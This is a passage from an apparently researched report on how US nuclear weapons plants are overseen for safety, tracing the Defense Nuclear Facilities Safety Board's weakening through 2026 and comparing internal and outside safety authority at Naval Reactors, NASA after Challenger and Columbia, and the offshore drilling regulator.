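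These are prominent cases and probably slower than average. A long delay can also mean that the Board refused to accept a superficial repair. But the Board has repeatedly issued recommendations on the same subjects, including Hanford's waste tanks in 1990, 1992, 1993 and 2012, and Pantex in 1998, 2015 and 2019. Some hazards need attention for as long as the material exists, so a closed recommendation may mean only that conditions were acceptable at the time.

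### Evidence from outside the Board

Much of the evidence for the Board's success comes from the Board itself, including the history it commissioned from Offenhauer. The law requires the Board to report every year on the safety improvements that resulted from its work, and it describes its best cases when it asks Congress for money. But DOE confirms some of the results, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of a body that criticizes it.

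Independent reviewers have mostly examined how the Board is managed. In 2018 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies on management, and the inspector general for the NRC and the Board found that the Board's members were badly divided. They also found that staff morale was low and that the Board had become less effective in dealing with DOE and Congress. GAO's 2025 review found that the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from outside reviewers, including all seven of GAO's own. That is good evidence of better management, but GAO did not try to measure whether the weapons plants had become safer.

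Safety failures at the sites the Board oversees are a rougher test of its work. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos, one of those sites, stopped most work in the plutonium building because its staff had repeatedly broken the rules that prevent an accidental chain reaction. Some of the work did not resume for more than three years. In the 1990s the Board had issued three recommendations about such accidents, and it has closed all of them. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, also under the Board's oversight, because workers had packed the drum with an absorbent that reacted with the waste. About twenty people received small doses, and the repository closed for almost three years.

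Since 1989, the plants have had no release or fire on the scale of Hanford's early releases or the fires at Rocky Flats. But for most of that time they made far less plutonium and far fewer weapons, environmental agencies gained more authority over their waste, and DOE strengthened its own safety rules, partly on the Board's advice. The return of large-scale pit production at Los Alamos and Savannah River will be a harder test for the Board, because DOE will again have urgent deliveries to make.

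## How the Board's influence has been limited

When pit production resumes, the Board will have fewer powers than it had in 2024. It no longer has enough members to issue a formal recommendation, and since January 2026 DOE has not shared some information that the Board's staff had received for years. A licensing regulator, which DOE nearly asked Congress for in the 1990s, would be in a stronger position because it could refuse a license to an operator that withheld information.

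### The outside regulator DOE almost accepted

In January 1995 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, asked a committee whether outsiders should regulate safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Its chairmen were John Ahearne, the former NRC chairman who had led DOE's safety advisory committee in 1987, and Gerard Scannell, who had run the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the agency that enforces workplace safety in private industry.

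That December the committee recommended outside regulation of nearly every aspect of safety at the sites. Its members thought that DOE's internal rules were confusing and that the public would not trust a department that checked its own work. The committee wanted OSHA to handle ordinary workplace hazards, but it did not decide whether the NRC or a strengthened Board should regulate nuclear safety.

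O'Leary chose the NRC, and in December 1996, a month before she left office, she announced that DOE would seek a law to transfer nuclear safety regulation to it in stages over about ten years. The NRC had turned this job down in 1987 but was now willing to take it if Congress provided the money and staff. It also gained some experience in March 1997, when it took over regulation of two uranium enrichment plants, in Ohio and Kentucky, that the AEC had built in the 1950s to supply the weapons program.

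The next secretary, Federico Peña, wanted a trial first. NRC staff inspected three sites as if they were NRC licensees, but could not enforce their findings. The sites were the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a building at Oak Ridge that processes radioactive elements, and a storage pool for used fuel at Savannah River. The NRC concluded in 1999 that it could regulate such facilities under its existing system with few changes to the buildings or procedures.

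DOE drew the opposite conclusion from the same trials. Under Bill Richardson, who had replaced Peña, it decided in 1999 not to ask for the law. Its officials saw no safety benefit large enough to justify the cost. They also pointed to unsettled questions, such as whether DOE or its contractor should hold a license.

The two agencies never agreed on what outside regulation would cost. The NRC expected modest costs at the three places it had inspected, and DOE expected much higher ones. Neither could confidently extrapolate to the weapons complex, because none of those places made weapons parts. In fiscal year 1998, the NRC spent about $470 million and the Board about $17 million. A regulator for the weapons complex would not have needed the NRC's whole budget, but it would have cost far more than an adviser like the Board. The largest expense might have been repairing old buildings that could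 not meet the terms of a license, and the amount would have depended on how strict those terms were.

Congress had also asked the Board for its opinion, and in November 1998 the Board argued against being replaced or given a regulator's powers. It said that rules written for commercial reactors would fit weapons plants badly, because most of the plants are one of a kind. It also said that licensing would be slow and expensive and could interfere with defense work. The Board thought binding powers would add little because DOE was already acting on its advice.

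The Board had an obvious interest in its own survival, but it did not ask to become the regulator, a role Ahearne's committee had suggested for it. Its argument also fit the evidence in 1998, when DOE had accepted every formal recommendation, though it often carried them out late. But the argument depended on DOE continuing to cooperate.

In 1999 Congress turned its attention to reports that China had stolen American warhead designs. It responded by creating NNSA, a semi-independent weapons agency inside DOE, and the proposal for an outside safety regulator faded.

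### A chairman against his own agency

The next serious proposal to change the Board came from its chairman, Sean Sullivan, who suggested in June 2017 that the White House abolish it. Sullivan was a former submarine officer whom President Trump had put in charge of the Board that January. The administration had asked agencies for ideas to shrink the government. Sullivan called the Board a relic of the Cold War and estimated that closing it would save about $31 million a year. He thought DOE could now oversee the plants without outside help.

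DOE's own safety system had improved greatly since 1988. But the Board had pushed for many of those improvements, and they might not last without it. And Los Alamos had only recently restarted the last of the plutonium work it stopped in 2013 over safety violations. Congress did not act on the proposal, and Sullivan resigned early in 2018. His successor, Bruce Hamilton, then announced a plan to cut the staff by about a third while stationing more inspectors at the sites, but Congress blocked it.

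According to GAO, the two outside reviews of 2018 attributed most of the Board's problems to conflict among its members, which had led members and staff to lose confidence in each other. The Board's employee engagement score was about 39 out of 100 in 2017 and had recovered to 70 by 2024.

### Order 140.1

DOE restricted the Board's access while the Board was at its weakest. Order 140.1, which DOE issued in May 2018, set new terms for dealing with the Board in four areas:

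- It defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers.
- It confined the Board to the more hazardous nuclear facilities.
- It let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations.
- It made contractors clear their answers to the Board with DOE.

DOE said it was replacing an outdated manual and wanted to speak with one voice. A department can reasonably want to know what its contractors tell an overseer, but the order also let DOE decide what the Board needed to see, and the law gave that decision to the Board. GAO reached the same conclusion in 2020.

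The Board held public hearings on the order, and Congress responded in December 2019 in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The act confirmed that the Board's mission covers workers and narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. The Secretary may now refuse only people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The act also barred the Board from publishing DOE's internal deliberations, which implies that the Board is entitled to see them.

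Congress dealt with the Board's internal conflict in the same act. It created the position of executive director to run the staff, so that members would have less reason to fight over daily management. It also stopped members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the second change was meant to move out members who were not working together.

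DOE replaced Order 140.1 with a version that recognized the Board's right to see drafts, but the two agencies still disagreed about what the new version meant. At Congress's direction, they formally settled the dispute in the Board's favor by signing a detailed agreement on access in February 2022 and adding a supplement that June.

### Down to one member

The limit on how long members can stay after their terms expire removed the members who had quarreled, but it also made it easier to leave the Board without members. Nomination and confirmation took more than a year for each of the two members serving in 2025. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is vacant, so a member who is confirmed late serves only the rest of the term. The Board last had all five members in 2017.

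The Board first lacked its quorum of three members from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term on 18 October 2025 and could not stay on because there was no longer a quorum to preserve. His departure left Patricia Lee, a radiation safety specialist, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

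The law lets the Board work without a quorum for about a year. After that, GAO explains, the Board can do little more than offer non-binding advice, which doesn't require the public reply that a formal recommendation does. The Board issued its most recent formal recommendation in January 2024, three months into the first gap. In a later gap, the one-year period ended at the end of January 2026. GAO had warned that the Board could lose the power to issue formal recommendations even earlier, when it fell to one member.

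| Power | Position after a year without a quorum |
|---|---|
| Issuing formal recommendations | Lost |
| Holding public hearings | Lost |
| Inspecting sites and reviewing designs | Continues |
| Sending letters of advice | Continues |
| Requiring DOE to report on a subject | Continues, because Summers delegated it to senior staff before he left |
| Access to sites, people and documents | Continues, according to the Board, but some DOE officials disagree |

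When the Board lost the ability to hold hearings, it may also have lost the power to issue subpoenas, since the same provision of the law grants both. Lee probably could not issue a subpoena alone.

Vacancies only partly explain the Board's recent silence. It had a quorum from July 2024 to January 2025 but issued no formal recommendation in that time.

As he left, Summers said the White House was vetting two candidates, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. If confirmed, they would restore a quorum. But thirteen months later, in mid-November 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* listed nobody for the Board. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and she can't serve a second one. If new nominations take as long as the last ones did, the Board could soon have no members.

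Putting the plants under NRC regulation would not have ruled out the loss of a quorum. The NRC also needs three commissioners for a quorum, and the president can now probably dismiss them at will. But a licensed operator needs the NRC's approval to start something new, so it would have to wait if the NRC lacked a quorum, whereas DOE can proceed without the Board.

### The refusals of 2026

In July 2025 the Board told Congress that DOE had denied it no information in the previous six months. In January 2026 it still reported no formal refusals, though it complained of late answers. In July 2026 Lee reported eight explicit denials in six months and called the Board's problems with access "the most significant in its history".

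Several of the denials followed a memo that James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office sent to field managers on 10 March 2026. They told managers who thought a request from the Board might exceed its authority, or who weren't sure, to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers. They also barred managers from giving the Board drafts of safety standards.

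They had some grounds for this. Field offices had complained that the Board's staff were asking about matters outside the Board's authority, which doesn't cover non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves. Officials may also write less candidly if an outside agency will read their drafts.

Lee disputed the memo in a 29 April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. She pointed out that the law entitles the Board to whatever access "the Board considers necessary", including access to weapons information it needs for its work. DOE's case is weakest on drafts, because Congress changed the law in 2019 after DOE had taken the same position, and DOE's current order accepts the change. McConnell and Sosson also relied on executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some advice confidential. A court might treat that claim differently because it rests on the Constitution.

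DOE officials told GAO in 2025 that the Board's vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to Lee, some career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer. She replied that DOE's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the Board has.

The dispute stopped at least one safety review. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers while they assemble and take apart warheads, and stray current in a warhead could be very dangerous. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers. NNSA and its contractors met the staff twice, then suspended cooperation on 11 March while NNSA considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. The review was still on hold in July. NNSA also granted permanent exemptions from DOE's basic nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex. It would not show the Board its experts'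 reasons, saying they were for internal use.

At the Nevada site, NNSA cut off the Board's access to regular reports, planning meetings and databases. It later resumed sending some of the reports, with parts blacked out. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access there in late November.

DOE has been rewriting its safety rules and has stopped using the system through which the Board commented on drafts. One of the documents the Board requested but did not receive concerns dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The AEC adopted an early version of that requirement in 1971, after criticism from Gofman and Tamplin. SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) quotes an August report in the Seattle Times that DOE had already relaxed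 some standards, including exposure limits.

DOE also missed reporting deadlines on older hazards. After DOE rejected the Board's recommendation about tritium at Savannah River in 2019, the Board had to settle for requiring a yearly progress report by letter. DOE did not send the progress report due in April 2026 or a report on preventing accidental chain reactions due in January.

The Board's staff consider these denials worse than those of 2018, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against pit production. The Board is also less able to fight them. In 2018 it could hold hearings, and Congress changed the law within about nineteen months. Lee can report to Congress, as she did in July, but DOE had not responded to that report when Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, asked the Board's spokesperson about it. Its article, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports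 on DOE ops*, also covers the Board's decision to stop publishing many of its regular reports from the sites. Outsiders had relied on those reports to follow conditions inside the plants.

### More plutonium, fewer federal staff

Los Alamos is supposed to be making 30 pits a year by 2030. It finished the first one for a new warhead in October 2024. In August 2025 NNSA's acting administrator set up a team to improve production and asked it to reconsider, among other things, some safety requirements, such as controls against accidental chain reactions. Some old requirements may well be unnecessary. The Board asked for the team's draft plan by 24 October 2025 and was still waiting for it in July 2026.

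By then, the Board's staff had reviewed the safety analysis for the plutonium building. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the staff found DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety repairs. Delayed projects included fire protection meant to work after an earthquake. Parts of the analysis also relied on assumptions that nobody could verify.

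The federal employees who supervise DOE's contractors are supposed to catch such problems before the Board does. GAO reported large losses among those staff in 2026 (Defense Daily; Nuclear News, *GAO*, 2026; The Spokesman-Review).

| Federal staff | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | 1,991 in late 2024 | 1,755 in early 2026 | –12% |
| DOE's cleanup office | 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 | 856 in fiscal year 2025 | –33% |
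| Hanford | 305 at the start of fiscal year 2025 | 209 at the end | –31% |

These figures include people who didn't work on safety, and they overstate the loss of safety supervision if most of those who left were clerks and accountants. But GAO found shortages in jobs it considered critical to the cleanup, and at Hanford it was particularly concerned about the lack of engineers and scientists. In 2024, before most of the recent departures, GAO linked understaffing in the cleanup office to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026, fewer than half the number it had lost since 2023.

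Supervision of the plants briefly became even thinner in the autumn of 2025. When Congress failed to pass a budget, DOE furloughed most of NNSA's federal employees, while contractors continued their nuclear work. The Board kept its own staff working, so its inspectors were among the few federal employees still monitoring the plants.

The administration has been more generous with the Board's budget than with its membership. It asked Congress for $45 million for the Board in fiscal year 2026, and Congress provided $42 million. It asked for $45 million again for 2027, enough for 120 staff, citing planned growth in weapons production, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). Summers said in October 2025 that the White House had strongly supported the Board. The Board had avoided layoffs, employed 106 people and was hiring more. About 300 people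 had applied for two resident inspector jobs.

This evidence counts against the idea that the White House set out to close the Board. Summers spoke before the refusals of 2026, but the administration repeated its budget request after they began. The White House and DOE's weapons managers may want different things. Still, a larger budget can pay for more engineers without getting them into meetings or requiring the Secretary to answer them.

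SRS Watch says that a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory on 28 October 2026 released radioactive material, and that the Board had warned about the laboratory's fire suppression. The Board can write to DOE about the problem again, but it can't issue a formal recommendation until the Senate confirms two more members.

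## Programs that kept safety authority inside: the Navy and NASA

The naval reactor program, which builds and maintains the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers, has an excellent safety record. It belonged to the same agencies as the weapons plants, worked under similar secrecy and was just as free from outside regulation. The serious trouble at the weapons plants therefore doesn't prove on its own that they needed an outside regulator.

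### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, started the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, and in a dispute he used whichever gave him more authority. His successors still hold two posts, and the current director, Admiral Bill Houston, is also a deputy administrator of NNSA, DOE's weapons agency. The director's term is eight years, compared with an average of about three for Secretaries of Energy. President Reagan set the term in 1982, and Congress later put the arrangement into law.

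Naval Reactors designs and buys the Navy's reactors, decides whether they are safe, and sets the rules sailors follow to run them. It is also responsible for radiation protection and for selecting, training and assigning personnel, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2021), and a small headquarters staff controls all of this work. Congress kept the program outside the Board's jurisdiction, and the NRC does not license warship reactors, so no outside safety agency can order Naval Reactors to change them.

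The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Gray Book* (2025) counts 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024, about as many as the civilian industry has. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a later article from the military news service DVIDS, puts the total since 1948 at 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years. The Navy says none of them has had a reactor accident.

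This record is impressive but doesn't prove that the Navy's reactors are safer than licensed ones. American power reactors have run for about 5,100 reactor-years, with one meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have had roughly a one in five chance of reaching 7,700 reactor-years without one. Naval reactors are also smaller than commercial ones and usually run well below full power, so they contain less radioactive material and are easier to cool.

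The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. Later surveys of the wreck found no sign that the fuel had leaked, and the Navy doesn't count the sinking as a reactor accident.

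Freedom from outside regulation can't explain the Navy's success, because the Army also ran reactors under the AEC and had the same freedom. In January 1961, an operator at one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out by hand, and the reactor exploded, killing all three men on duty.

### What might take the place of a regulator

The clearest difference between Naval Reactors and the weapons plants is technical knowledge. DOE's staff knew less about the department's reactors than its contractors did, whereas Rickover hired engineers who could check a contractor's calculations. He also posted representatives at shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him. His office had an easier job in one respect, because it mostly dealt with variations on one kind of reactor, while many of the weapons plants were one of a kind.

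Naval Reactors is also partly separate from the officers who need the ships. A fleet commander may want a submarine at sea by a certain date, but he doesn't write the safety requirements for its reactor and can't waive them. This internal separation is incomplete because Naval Reactors has its own interest in nuclear propulsion. Rickover, for example, spent years lobbying Congress for more nuclear-powered ships.

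The program's admirers most often mention its selection and training. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join, and his successors have continued the practice. In an anniversary speech, Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, credited rigorous training for a "near flawless safety record" (Hruby, in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*). But training doesn't always transfer to a different plant. The operators who cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island had all served in the nuclear Navy, where they had learned not to let the pressurizer fill with water.

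Rickover put more weight on personal responsibility. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* quotes a saying of his about it: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." The engineers who approve a naval reactor belong to the office that has to keep it running for decades, and they can't say afterward that a regulator approved the design. With an eight-year term, a director is also likely to still be in office when some of his decisions go wrong.

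The Navy also has a practical reason for caution. Its nuclear ships are allowed to visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and the ships are useful partly because of this access. Many of those governments would probably withdraw permission after a serious accident. The weapons plants lacked this incentive because they did not need permission from foreign governments, and their main customer wanted plutonium.

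All these explanations are plausible, and nobody can separate their effects with only one such program to study. Some would also be hard to copy. An agency can adopt an eight-year term by law, but Rickover had more than thirty years to train staff in his methods.

### How far outsiders can check the Navy's record

Most of the evidence for the Navy's record comes from Naval Reactors, which publishes a good deal. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2026), for example, covers doses since 1958 and has chapters on injury claims, audits and abnormal occurrences. But Houston, who is responsible for delivering the reactors, also approves the program's safety reports, and members of his staff write them, as the title page of *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and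 Petit, 2026) shows. The program also published no *Gray Book*, its general annual report, from 2021 to 2024, according to the *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (Naval Reactors Historical Association, 2025).

Outside agencies have checked parts of the program. The NRC and its safeguards committee have reviewed new naval reactor designs, though only as advisers, and the Environmental Protection Agency has tested the water in harbors that nuclear ships use. GAO, which was then very critical of the weapons plants, spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and training sites and told Congress in 1991 that it had found no significant deficiencies. GAO's finding is probably the best independent evidence in the program's favor, but it is 35 years old.

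A good reputation can also discourage scrutiny of a program. When NNSA (2004) reviewed its safety management, it left out Naval Reactors because of the program's "already established and recognized strong safety program".

The Navy has disclosed misconduct by its nuclear sailors. In 2007 it found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required tests of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a training site in South Carolina. These disclosures are a good sign, but they concerned people far below headquarters. The program would find it harder to disclose that its own director had approved a bad design. Rickover's career gives some reason for concern. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting tens of thousands of dollars in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines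 for his program.

### Challenger

NASA, the civilian space agency, also kept safety decisions in-house, and it lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. The first shuttle, Challenger, broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. Managers at NASA's Marshall center challenged this advice in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

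The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that no one from the safety staff sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. The commissioners heard many hours of testimony before they realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

NASA had such a staff, but it was small and badly placed. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had about twenty people at headquarters. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety. At Marshall, the safety staff reported to the manager whose engineers developed the hardware.

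NASA had overseen safety better during the Moon program. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission thought the "extensive and redundant" safety program of those years had become ineffective by 1986, as managers tried to launch shuttles more often. An internal safety staff depends on its agency's leaders for money and attention, so it can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to abolish it.

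The commission recommended a new safety office, independent of the programs, whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office in 1986.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage in orbit, but the mission's managers didn't pursue the request. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and the managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to finish a major stage of the space station by 19 February 2004. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned.

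NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. This account "did not reflect reality", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). The shuttle's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

The safety office NASA had created after Challenger never got the authority the commission had intended. It wrote policy and gave advice, but it didn't control the safety staff at NASA's centers, and the shuttle program paid for much of their work. The program could also waive its own requirements. By the investigators' count, the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Many of these parts had no practical replacement, so granting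 a waiver was not always careless, but the people who granted waivers also had to keep the shuttle flying.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced both shuttle accidents to decisions by the White House and Congress as well as to NASA's organizational structure. Funding was a large part of this. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40 percent in the 1990s. A stronger safety office would still have had to work within that budget, but it might have made the effect of the cuts harder to ignore.

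Stephen Turcotte, a rear admiral among the investigators, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers. They also wanted a separate safety organization with authority at every level, according to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now reprinted. Headquarters would fund the technical authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

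### The Navy as a model

The investigators pointed to Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE rather than proposing a separate agency to license shuttles. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher to keep submarines from flooding. Eccles (2014) describes how SUBSAFE auditors check each submarine before its sea trials and inspect the shipyards and other organizations that work on it. The Navy also practices what Eccles calls "Balanced Separation of Authorities", in which a manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that the technical authority has accepted, and a third group verifies the work. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, wasn't fully certified.

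The investigators admired how managers at Naval Reactors asked for dissenting opinions and looked harder at a decision when nobody dissented. Since 1996, the program had also taught thousands of its people about the mistakes that led to the Challenger accident.

The investigators who praised the naval program had help from insiders. The Naval Reactors Historical Association names five people from the program who served on the investigation's analysis and support team, including one who still worked at the program's headquarters. They knew its methods better than outsiders did, but were probably less inclined to criticize it harshly.

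The Navy's example therefore supports internal safety authority only under demanding conditions. Both of its programs separate technical decisions from ship schedules, and the technical side can refuse approval. NASA also had a safety staff, but the shuttle program could usually proceed without that staff's consent.

### What NASA changed

NASA had been studying the Navy before the accident. It began exchanging visits with SUBSAFE in August 2002, and its engineers began studying Naval Reactors in January 2003, the month Columbia was launched (NASA, *NNBE Progress Report 2*, 2003). In late 2003 the agency opened an engineering and safety center that could independently test and analyze a program's problems (NASA, 2004). A separate internal NASA review in 2004 warned that the agency's safety and engineering organizations still "lack authority and independence".

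NASA set up the technical authority next, in 2005. The agency put its chief engineer in charge of technical requirements and had him appoint specialists who could approve or refuse waivers. In 2006 it revised the system so that engineers and safety officers at each center worked with the program while also reporting through their own chain of command.

In 2005, an outside task group monitoring NASA's return to flight accepted NASA's plan for the authority but found that the agency had not fully met three technical recommendations, including one on stopping the loss of foam. Seven of the group's members, including William Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy, added a much harsher statement criticizing NASA's leaders for not setting clear standards or holding people to them.

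The new arrangement faced its first serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. Neither man appealed, because they thought the crew could shelter in the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

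This time, two senior officials put their safety objections on record, and Griffin had to take personal responsibility for rejecting them. But he was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired, so the final decision still belonged to someone with a schedule to keep. He may have been right about the risk, but a regulator with the power to refuse a launch would have made him wait.

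NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after the Columbia accident without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate NASA would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more flights safely.

NASA made an encouraging decision in August 2024, after several thrusters had failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule. It chose to bring the capsule back from the space station without a crew, although Boeing thought it was safe enough for the two astronauts who had flown up in it. NASA's technical authorities supported the decision. The choice was easier than those the shuttle's managers faced, because another company's capsule could bring the crew home.

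### Evidence from 144 agencies

Naval Reactors and NASA are only two cases, and they support different conclusions. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan looked for a pattern across the federal government, using ratings that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programs between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each rating that scored, from 0 to 100, how well a program had met its goals. He averaged these scores within each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programs with more funding.

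| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other duties | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9 points lower than the rest. If the two groups were really alike, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan adjusted for funding and each agency's political leaning, and again when he compared agencies only within the same department.

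Carrigan found no sign that mixed agencies neglected regulation to protect their other work, which is what the usual theory of conflicting duties predicts. They scored 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the others, so they were about equally weak at both. Some of the weakness seems to come from confusion. In surveys of federal employees, 29 percent of staff at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. This difference accounted for only part of the gap in performance.

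The ratings have serious limits as evidence about safety. They measure whether programs met their official goals, and an agency can meet its inspection goals and still miss the fault that causes a disaster. Agencies with conservative reputations got higher scores from the Bush administration's budget office, which is why Carrigan had to adjust for politics. Only eleven agencies did nothing but regulate. Congress may also give mixed duties to agencies whose work is already harder, and in that case splitting them would not raise their scores by 9 points.

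Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with several programs struggled largely when they had to support and restrain the same people or companies. The AEC's dealings with utilities fit this description. Naval Reactors has no comparable private industry to license, but the weapons plants didn't either, so this finding can't explain why Naval Reactors did so much better than the plants.

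### What a split can lose

Two agencies may each need information that the other has. In 2010, after the financial crisis, some members of Congress wanted to stop the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from supervising banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that examining banks gave the Federal Reserve knowledge it needed to set interest rates and lend in emergencies, and Congress let it continue supervising banks.

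In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of earlier research, Carrigan and Poole (2015) conclude that every structure involves a trade-off of this kind. Combining duties can blur an agency's goals, but it also helps people share information and avoids duplicated work. They add that formal structure doesn't determine how an agency behaves. Staff in one agency may work in different cities and rarely speak, and staff in separate agencies may have the same training and think alike. In the NRC's early years, for example, the AEC's former regulators kept their old methods.

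### The offshore drilling agency

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department office that leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, announced that he would divide the service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

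The service had itself been created to fix problems blamed on dividing offshore work between agencies. Until 1982, one agency sold offshore leases while another supervised drilling and collected royalties. Applications piled up, companies underpaid, and thieves stole oil from the fields. An independent commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The House Appropriations Committee blamed the division of work for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" and supported combining the offshore duties.

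Carrigan doubts many critics' claim that the service went easy on drillers because it wanted their royalties, since the revenue and drilling staffs hardly worked together. In 2008 the revenue office in Colorado had 56 percent of the service's accounting and budget staff but only 5 percent of its engineers and investigators. Louisiana, the center of offshore operations, had 69 percent of the engineers and investigators and almost none of the accountants. This separation made it hard for auditors to get the drilling data they needed to check what companies owed.

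Leasing and safety were much more closely linked, and Carrigan takes the charge of conflict more seriously here. The same part of the service handled both, and its staff often used the same studies for both. According to a review of his 2017 book from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which he has co-directed, Carrigan concludes that if the service did neglect safety, it did so because of political and public pressure for more drilling over its last fifteen years, and that the close link between leasing and safety helped that pressure reach the regulators. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians but would not have been responsible for selling leases.

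Other problems had little to do with combined duties. The service had too few inspectors, and some in its Lake Charles, Louisiana, office accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. An employee explained that many inspectors had worked on the same platforms as the companies' staff and that "they grew up in the same towns," ties that would remain if the inspectors moved to a new agency.

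The Interior Department is recombining leasing and safety oversight. It announced the plan in April 2026 as a way to increase efficiency and speed up permits, according to the AP. In July, Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Interior says the merger will improve coordination and keep existing safety standards (Offshore, *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*). Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate whether it will weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

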